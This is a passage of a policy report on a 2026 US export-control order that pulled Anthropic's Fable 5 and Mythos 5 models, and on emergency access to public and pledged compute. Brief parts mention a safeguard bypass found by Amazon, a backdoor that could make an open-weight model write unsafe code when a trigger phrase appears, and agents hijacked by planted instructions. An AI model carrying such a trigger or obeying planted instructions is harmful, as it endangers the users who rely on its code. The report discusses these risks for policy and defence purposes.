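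The government may have had other worries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

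Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, all of which other public models could also find. It had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had not opposed the release. The company also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and that developers could hardly release anything if the government recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow bypass.

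Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures on June 14, and SC Media later counted 126, at least 26 of them from current or former chief security officers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the signatories' complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and a Chinese model could also do what had alarmed the White House.

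The letter had critics, even among opponents of the order. Davi Ottenheimer, a security expert, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because they were not in Glasswing.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models were given the most serious task from Amazon's research, demonstrating an attack on one software flaw. All eight succeeded, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's research and also thought the government had overreacted, although Anthropic had given her the document and she signed the open letter. The government has published no tests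 of its own. But even if the bypass was harmless, foreign intelligence services might be able to misuse the models in other ways, which was the risk Lutnick cited.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says this type of letter is not new, but calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

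*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, which makes it a poor basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans.

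Export law usually applies to something that moves, such as a chip or a file of source code. A user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control remote access.

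For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. It is unclear whether answering a question releases the technology behind the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because the department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

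The department's best reply is that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. On this view, each answer gives away a little of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the rule on deemed exports expressly leaves out the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

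In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the Defense Production Act dispute, considers another theory, under which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. That theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was disputed. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible but noted that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

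A court might have settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, sued the government on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with regulators may get faster results than suing them.

The government has not given up the power. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that such letters need no formal approval from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. In November the bureau issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that restricts exports of AI chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and certain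 other countries. The rule still treats the chip as the controlled export, so it does little to support the department's claim that using a model is an export.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. According to the US official cited by Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more fixes, and the agency heads gradually approved them.

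In his letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed named American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable 5. The government approved whole organisations, so it did not have to check each employee's nationality.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In more than 99 percent of cases, it stops the technique that Amazon found, and it passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made Fable 5 slightly less useful to customers than before.

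Anthropic made four further commitments when the controls ended:

- It will give designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
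- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

An executive order of June 2 had already created a voluntary system under which developers can share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Early testing should help in a later emergency, because officials can raise objections before anyone depends on the model. But it is unlikely to prevent another shutdown unless the government and developers also agree on which discoveries would justify one. The government tested Fable 5 before its launch and still ordered its withdrawal within three days.

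The promised compute would let government testers examine a model without competing with paying customers for chips. Anthropic has not published how much compute it will provide. If the chips are in ordinary commercial data centres, they won't help analysts who need a model on a classified network.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Judging by Anthropic's tests, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might let the government request repairs for minor problems and reserve shutdowns for severe ones, but nothing yet requires the government to use it.

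Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators sought firmer rules in a letter to the administration published by the U.S. Senate (2026) on August 3. They asked it to explain the criteria for imposing and lifting such restrictions, and how a company could get notice, present evidence and appeal. They gave the administration 30 days to reply.

### What customers lost

Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and the programming tool GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at the same time. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed, while new requests silently fell back to a substitute. Every other Claude model stayed available, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 under the same contract.

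The damage was limited because Fable 5 was new. The research firm Gartner noted that it had been live for only three days, and Forrester's *Total Recall* found that most companies had not yet built it into their systems in any important way. A model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would have been much harder to replace.

There is no public count of customers who switched to another developer, and few had a good reason to, because they could not easily buy an equally strong model elsewhere in June. GPT-5.5 was available, but OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners when it launched them late that month. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June release, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The choice had improved by July 12, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be clearly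 in the same class as Fable and Mythos.

The senators reported that shares in one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the order. The rise suggests investors expected customers to turn to Chinese models, but it does not show that many did.

Defenders probably lost more than ordinary businesses did. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete automated attack, which is something security teams use to test their defences. Glasswing members could presumably still use Mythos Preview, since the order covered only the two new models, but they lost the improvements in Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. The NSA's red teams also lost Mythos 5.

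Foreign defenders waited longer for access. The June 26 list included only American institutions, and four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international Glasswing partners. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, though the order was not the only cause of the delay.

### What would have shortened the outage

If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have complied with the order and kept serving Americans, perhaps without any outage. But checking each person who logs in would not be enough. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the controls could also apply to software that sends requests automatically, to a company's internal tools and to AI agents. An American bank, for example, may have one account with Anthropic and thousands of employees from dozens of countries who use the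 model through the bank's own software. Anthropic would have to rely on the bank to block its foreign employees.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That would help it comply with a similar order, but foreign users would still lose access. Even with this information, Americans might have lost access in June, because Lutnick reportedly wanted the models offline. To cut off Americans as well, the government would have needed another legal power or more pressure on the company, since export law covers only exports and transfers to foreigners.

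A list of approved organisations would have been quicker than individual checks. Anthropic had already vetted the members of Glasswing, but the government took two weeks to name the institutions that could have Mythos 5 back. If the two sides had agreed before the launch which organisations would keep access during a suspension, Lutnick could have exempted them on June 12. Power companies and hospitals would not have had to wait for negotiations about a public model.

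Customers can also prepare by arranging access to a second developer's models in advance. The hypothetical water utility in the first section needed 12 days to gain access to a restricted model that was already running. If it had lost Mythos 5 on June 12 and only then applied elsewhere, it would have started work on June 24, two days before American institutions began to get Mythos 5 back. If it had already had trained staff and an approved account with a second developer, it could have switched the same evening.

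Many companies already use several developers' models. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81 percent of large companies ran at least three model families. But they may not have tested one model as a replacement for another. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a company needs to run its own typical tasks on the substitute and record which ones fail. It should also make sure its software reports when it has switched models. Otherwise a security team may believe Fable 5 checked its code when a weaker model did.

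A second American developer protects a customer better against a dispute with one company than against a US government decision. The government restricted Anthropic's models and influenced the release of OpenAI's within the same month. Only a foreign model or an open-weight model that the customer runs itself would be largely outside the government's control, and either would be less capable.

### Allies discover the kill switch

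On the evening of June 12, a US export-control order left allied governments with no more access to Fable 5 than America's adversaries had. Before that month's G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz (AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026)). Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about their dependence but "never really felt" it.

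The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that by June 25 the Commission had held talks with the White House about restoring access. In May the Commission had needed only Anthropic's agreement to give ENISA a model, but now it also needed the US government's consent.

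One proposal was that the EU pool its compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. That would help in a market shock, but the five would still need a model to run on their chips. In Britain, a group of companies including the defence contractor BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Even if they succeed, training the model will take far too long to help in the next few emergencies.

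*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as part of a wider change in which governments decide who may use frontier AI as a matter of national security, with little public debate. Hurel foresees three harms. Each developer and government will set its own levels of access, so nobody will know what "trusted partner" means or how to appeal. Countries outside the United States will be shut out and turn to their own models or to Chinese ones. Developers that negotiate alone with Washington will have little power to resist its demands.

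Hurel accepts that governments may need early or restricted access to powerful models, but she wants them to obtain it under published rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, specifies when the EU's AI Office may demand information and test a model, whereas the American order of June 2 relies on a classified threshold. She proposes common definitions of access levels and public criteria for what triggers a review and who qualifies as trusted. Because formal standards take years, she would begin with minimum rules on what governments and developers must disclose.

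Such rules would make a sudden withdrawal easier to predict and challenge, but they would not stop a US government that considered the danger urgent. Before the next order, an ally could get more immediate protection by negotiating exemptions that list its cyber agency, hospitals and power companies by name. Lutnick's letter of June 26 shows that the department can approve a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, while a wider ban stays in force.

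## Pledged credits and public supercomputers

On October 8, 2026, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and usage credits to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. The European Union and its member states are buying AI supercomputers with public money. Both efforts are for research, but a government might try to redirect them in an emergency. A written EU rule requires the managers of its supercomputers to admit emergency users. No comparable rule is known for the American credits, which pay for computing time but reserve no chips.

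### The Genesis Mission pledge

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. In July 2026 he extended it to more than 15 agencies, with a federal commitment of $5 billion. Tech companies' contributions go to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the government set up in February to bring agencies and companies together in working groups, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists the amounts.

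| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

None of the pledged contributions are cash. The Vanguard USA, a news site, points out that the White House fact sheet leaves out over what period they will be delivered, how they will be divided among agencies and how they were valued. Nvidia and AMD mainly sell chips, so it is unclear how much of their $1.5 billion is computing time and how much is software or discounts.

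Even if the entire $2.4 billion pledge were computing time, it would be small compared with a leading developer's fleet. At about $5.34 per GPU-hour, the average price in Anthropic's first SpaceX lease, it would buy 449 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 51,000 GPUs for a year or 17,000 for three years. OpenAI was using an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the pledge would equal 3 percent of that fleet for one year or 1 percent for three. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on compute and infrastructure every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

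Only Amazon's terms are known in any detail. Its credits last up to three years, and agencies and their research partners must submit project proposals. Amazon applies the credits to winners' existing contracts, which would save the time needed to negotiate new ones in an emergency.

The larger problem is that credits don't guarantee an available machine. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* notes that it is unclear how companies will set capacity aside for scientists while demand and prices are so high. In a market shock, an agency with $10 million in credits would compete with everyone else for on-demand machines. To be sure of getting them, it would need a reservation or a rated order under the Defense Production Act.

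Credits, at least those from OpenAI and Anthropic, are more useful after a capability shock because the companies' models are already running. An agency with an account could start using one the same day if the developer agreed to the new purpose, though it would still have to pass the developer's checks to use a restricted cyber model. Anthropic has pledged 50% more in credits than it promised the first members of Project Glasswing.

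The companies might well agree to such a change. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, says in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) that companies invest in the mission first and expect revenue to follow. The hope of later sales gives them a reason to please the government but doesn't oblige them to deliver by a certain date.

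### National Compute and the National AI Research Resource

National Compute, a new American company, wants to pool computing capacity from many providers and sell it through one network. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian report based on Politico's, describes a working document that compares the network to the electricity grid. The capacity would come from laboratories and cloud companies with Nvidia or AMD chips or Google's TPUs. Users could buy time as they need it, reserve larger amounts or connect their own machines, and would pay only for what they use. Backers include the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe and several universities.

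The company aims to gather 2 gigawatts by 2030 and has 750 megawatts committed. At Colossus 1, a little over 300 megawatts supported about 220,000 GPUs, so 750 megawatts might support around 550,000, nearly a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But committed capacity may not be running yet. OpenAI said in April that it had secured 10 gigawatts in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*, but much of that was not yet available.

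If the network works as planned, it could spare users from applying to each owner separately, as the COVID-19 consortium did in 2020. A hospital group that lost its data centre could apply once and receive GPUs from whichever provider had some free. But the consortium's members donated computing time, whereas National Compute's suppliers need to earn money from their chips and will presumably have sold most of their capacity. The published accounts of the plan mention no right to displace paying customers in a crisis, and without one National Compute could only help users find spare capacity faster.

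National Compute also promised Genesis researchers $100 million in credits. This may be the same donation that the White House lists under AMP, so adding it to the $2.4 billion could count it twice.

One of its products, Grid Defense, is for testing AI systems before government bodies adopt them and is not an emergency service, despite its name. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, each agency gets its own confidential test criteria so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. An AI agent called Marshall then runs the tests. Applicants with government, military or university email addresses also receive $100 in credits, enough for about 19 GPU-hours at the SpaceX price.

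The National AI Research Resource, a similar public programme, began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation leads it, and agencies and companies contribute machines, credits, data and software. Researchers and teachers apply by proposing a project. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy ran one part of the pilot for work with sensitive data, which the 2020 consortium could not handle. That part would suit a hospital analysing patient records during an epidemic.

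It is unclear who could redirect the resource in an emergency. The contributors own most of what it offers, so the foundation would probably have to ask each of them, as the organisers did in 2020, though it would already know whom to contact.

### Europe's emergency rule

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is a partnership through which the EU, European countries and private members buy and run supercomputers. *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, put the machines' combined performance at about 900 petaflops, rising to about 2,000 in 2026. The COVID-19 consortium had about 600 petaflops. For AI, the number of suitable chips matters more. Slides from the ADR Association (2025), a European industry group for AI, data and robotics, project about 25,000 AI processors at each of the largest sites. If each processor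 counts as one H100, such a site equals 1.4 percent of OpenAI's fleet.

The regulation that governs EuroHPC, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has had an emergency clause since 2021. If the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director "shall grant direct access" to three kinds of user:

- services that the EU considers essential in an emergency, such as those for health or climate
- people managing an emergency or crisis
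- cases that the EU considers essential for its security and defence

The director therefore has no discretion to refuse. The earlier policy was weaker, as it let EuroHPC's Governing Board choose whether to give emergency users a small percentage of computing time without the usual competition. A presentation by ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence centre, described that policy a few months before the regulation.

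The clause probably covers only the EU's share of each machine's computing time, because it appears in an article about that share. The share depends on how much the EU paid and cannot exceed 50 percent of a top machine or 35 percent of a mid-range one. The countries that host the machine control the rest. At a site with 25,000 processors, the EU could offer at most 12,500 unless the host countries agreed to lend their share too.

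The regulation sets no deadline for granting access and leaves the practical arrangements to the Governing Board. A draft of EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), for a mid-range machine in Greece, gives the operator at least 15 working days' notice when the Board changes who may use the EU's share. It is unclear whether this notice period applies to emergency requests, which come from the director rather than the Board. If it does, a crisis team legally entitled to use the machine would have to wait three weeks for access.

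Neither the regulation nor the draft specifies whether the operator may stop running work. Supercomputers run jobs from a queue, and many centres limit each job to a day or two. An operator can therefore clear a large part of a machine within about two days by not starting new jobs. Stopping running jobs is faster, but their users lose all work since the last saved copy. A two-day delay would be acceptable for checking a country's hospital software but far too long for predicting where a flood will go next.

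The *Urgent Computing Policy recommendations whitepaper* (2024), from the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center in Poland, proposes a protocol for urgent access to Europe's most powerful supercomputers and rules for automating it, and estimates the cost of different scenarios. The proposal comes from a research project and does not bind the supercomputers' operators.

The need for secrecy could be another obstacle, as it was in the 2021 plan for an American reserve. The regulation requires most users to share openly what they learn. It exempts small companies doing their own innovation work, but does not expressly exempt emergency users such as a national cyber agency. It does allow cybersecurity work with both civilian and military uses, so the Board could presumably resolve the problem with a confidentiality rule.

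### The ordinary route is far too slow

Without an emergency request, a team has to enter an open competition. EuroCC Greece, a national competence centre, lists only two deadlines in 2026 for EuroHPC's standard type of access, March 30 and September 4. EuroHPC JU says results can take up to four months after the deadline. A team that missed the March deadline by a day might have had to wait until early January 2027 for a result, about nine months.

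The largest projects compete separately for time on LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and Jupiter in Germany. The latest deadline was October 19, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*. The University of Stuttgart tells its researchers to expect evaluation to take three months. Small test allocations have monthly deadlines. The AI factories, EuroHPC's centres for AI users, have a fast lane for small companies, but it is meant for developing products.

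EuroHPC can grant access without a competition to projects that the EU considers strategic. One is Destination Earth, which simulates the planet's climate and extreme weather. A EuroHPC JU decision on the project shows that the director assesses such a request and the Board then endorses the assessment. The Board endorsed the assessment for 2027 and 2028 in October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. An agency that expects to need a supercomputer in a crisis could seek similar standing access so that it would already have accounts, tested software and staff who know the machine.

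Europe also plans much larger sites called AI gigafactories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave them a legal basis in January. It states that each is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories, or roughly 75,000 to 100,000. The EU will pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment and receive computing time in proportion, so its share would equal at most about 17,000 processors per site. The Board has to write specific access rules for security projects, which are the obvious place to settle the notice period and what happens to running jobs before anyone signs a contract.

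### Britain's research machines

The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers for AI. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, equal to about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's fleet. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

In 2023 the government promised that the body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would have priority access to the resource. After a capability shock, the institute could use the machines to study the danger or to scan public software. It is unclear whether an official could order the same priority for a hospital or a water company, which would otherwise apply in the ordinary way. Because the state paid for the machines, ministers should find them easier to redirect than a private data centre.

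| Pool | Who can invoke emergency use | Can running jobs be stopped? | Normal route | Scale beside OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis credits | No known rule | No known rule | Project proposal for Amazon's credits, others unstated | 3% if spent in one year |
| National Compute | No known rule | No known rule | Purchase or reservation | Up to 32%, if all committed capacity were running |
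| National AI Research Resource | Unclear | Unclear | Project application | Unclear |
| EuroHPC | The EU, through the executive director | Not specified | Up to four months after a deadline | 1.4% for the largest sites |
| UK AI Research Resource | Unclear, but one institute has priority | Unclear | Project application | 0.3% for the largest machine |

### The EU Chips Act covers chips, not computing time

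The EU Chips Act, adopted in 2023, resembles the Defense Production Act but applies only to semiconductors. The Council of the European Union can declare a crisis only if the Commission proposes it and a chip shortage is so serious that critical sectors, such as health, energy or drinking water, cannot get or repair essential products. The declaration lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

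During a crisis the Commission can issue priority-rated orders to chip factories. These work much like American rated orders and also protect recipients from claims by customers whose orders are delayed. They bind only factories with a special status under the Act and companies that agreed, in return for public money, that they could receive such orders.

The power would do little for someone who needs AI compute. Like an American rated order, it does not bind factories in Taiwan. The Act also does not let the Commission order a cloud company to provide GPU time, which the US government can arguably do. A jump in AI hacking ability would not count as a crisis under the Act, because it would not cause a shortage of chips.

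Joint buying could help more. In a crisis, the Commission can buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to. Separately, the January 2026 regulation allows EuroHPC to sign framework contracts for advanced AI processors, which settle terms before anyone places an order. The EU would still be one of many customers waiting for chips, but a large joint order under an agreed contract should be more attractive to Nvidia than many small ones.

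### What a public supercomputer can run

A public supercomputer can run a closed model only if the developer agrees to put a copy on it, as OpenAI did with Venado at Los Alamos. The developer has to trust the operator to protect the parameters from theft, which is harder at a university centre with thousands of users than at a weapons laboratory. EuroHPC's emergency clause applies only to the computers, so it does not provide access to closed models.

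An open-weight model needs no such consent, and public machines are large enough to run one for many people. The January 2026 regulation expects Europe's best AI factories to develop mainly "middle-range" models, but an emergency calls for inference, which needs far fewer chips than training. Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each:

- The parameters occupy 1,000 gigabytes.
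- An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each provide 1,280 gigabytes, enough for one copy and some working memory.
- The EU's maximum share of a site with 25,000 such chips could hold about 780 copies.

If each copy handled 50 requests at once (an invented but modest figure), the site could serve 39,000 people or programs at the same time. That would be ample for the cyber agencies and hospitals of several countries.

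The operator of a public supercomputer would have to prepare before a crisis. On a typical supercomputer, a user submits a job and collects the results later, whereas a model that serves hospitals has to stay running and answer each request within seconds. The operator would need chips permanently assigned to the model, a secure connection from outside, and staff on call at night. LUMI's AMD chips may also require different software from the Nvidia chips at other sites. A centre could do all this in a quiet month and then keep one small copy of the model running for practice.

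The best open-weight models still lag the best closed ones by some months, so they suit a market shock better than a capability shock. They also come from China, and many officials worry about using Chinese models for security work. Running such a model on a European machine keeps the user's data away from its developer, which removes the usual objection to Chinese chatbots. But the model's behaviour still depends on its training, and a developer could train it to write subtly unsafe code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. No inspection of the parameters can reliably rule this out. A more ordinary risk is that the developer was careless about security. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack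 them. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to succeed, and newer Chinese models may resist such attacks better, but the finding is a good reason to test a model before relying on it.

Teams can manage these risks for some tasks. They can run the model on machines that can't send data out, have a person check every patch, and use a second model to look for flaws the first one missed. A model that controls pumps or answers patients directly is much harder to supervise.

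Less capable open-weight models from American and European companies avoid the political objection. The EU may also give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models, on condition that public authorities across Europe can use the results. A model built this way would be the most natural choice for a European emergency service if it proves good enough.

### Drafting agreements before a crisis

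EuroHPC has the power to admit emergency users but no published procedure suited to them, and the American pools may not have that power. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues for writing emergency arrangements before they are needed. The paper is about international rules on AI and makes no proposal for sharing compute, but much of its reasoning applies here.

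They observe that governments in a crisis have little time and tend to use whatever mechanisms already exist. Their example is a treaty amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American negotiators had a full draft ready years before enough countries were willing to accept it, so countries reached agreement in 2016 faster than if they had started without a draft. Drafting early is also easier politically, because governments can settle the wording and leave the hardest questions, such as who pays, for later.

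Wilkinson and colleagues think a useful draft needs a fixed purpose and fixed main obligations, separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis, and implementing bodies that are ready to enforce it. They also want national emergency powers that start automatically under predefined conditions, with oversight by courts and legislatures to prevent abuse.

An emergency compute agreement along these lines could have one part for hardware and another for models. The hardware part would specify which official can invoke it, what share of the machine becomes available, how much notice other users get, and how much computing time they receive later as compensation. The model part would list approved users and models and replace the duty to publish with a duty of confidentiality. The parties might need only the hardware part after a market shock and only the model part after a capability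 shock.

Automatic triggers are harder to write for AI emergencies than for floods. Although a loss of 20 percent of a country's data centre capacity is easy to measure, a dangerous jump in AI capability is not, and a test result that seems alarming when the agreement is drafted may be routine a year later. EuroHPC's clause avoids this problem by letting the EU decide what counts as an emergency. This makes the clause faster to invoke in an unforeseen situation, but ordinary users cannot know when they might lose access to the supercomputer.

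A private supplier would want payment for giving up control of its chips. At $5.34 per GPU-hour, renting 1,000 GPUs for a year costs about $47 million. A government could instead pay, say, 5 percent of that, or $2.3 million, for the right to take them over at a day's notice at the market price. The supplier would rent them to other customers on interruptible terms until then. (The 5 percent is hypothetical, and suppliers might ask for much more during a shortage.)

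The COVID-19 consortium managed without such preparation, but it supported only publishable work and used only machines that its members could spare. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that even a finished draft agreement depends on political will when a crisis comes. A draft would not have helped European users of Fable 5 in June 2026 unless the US government had also signed it.
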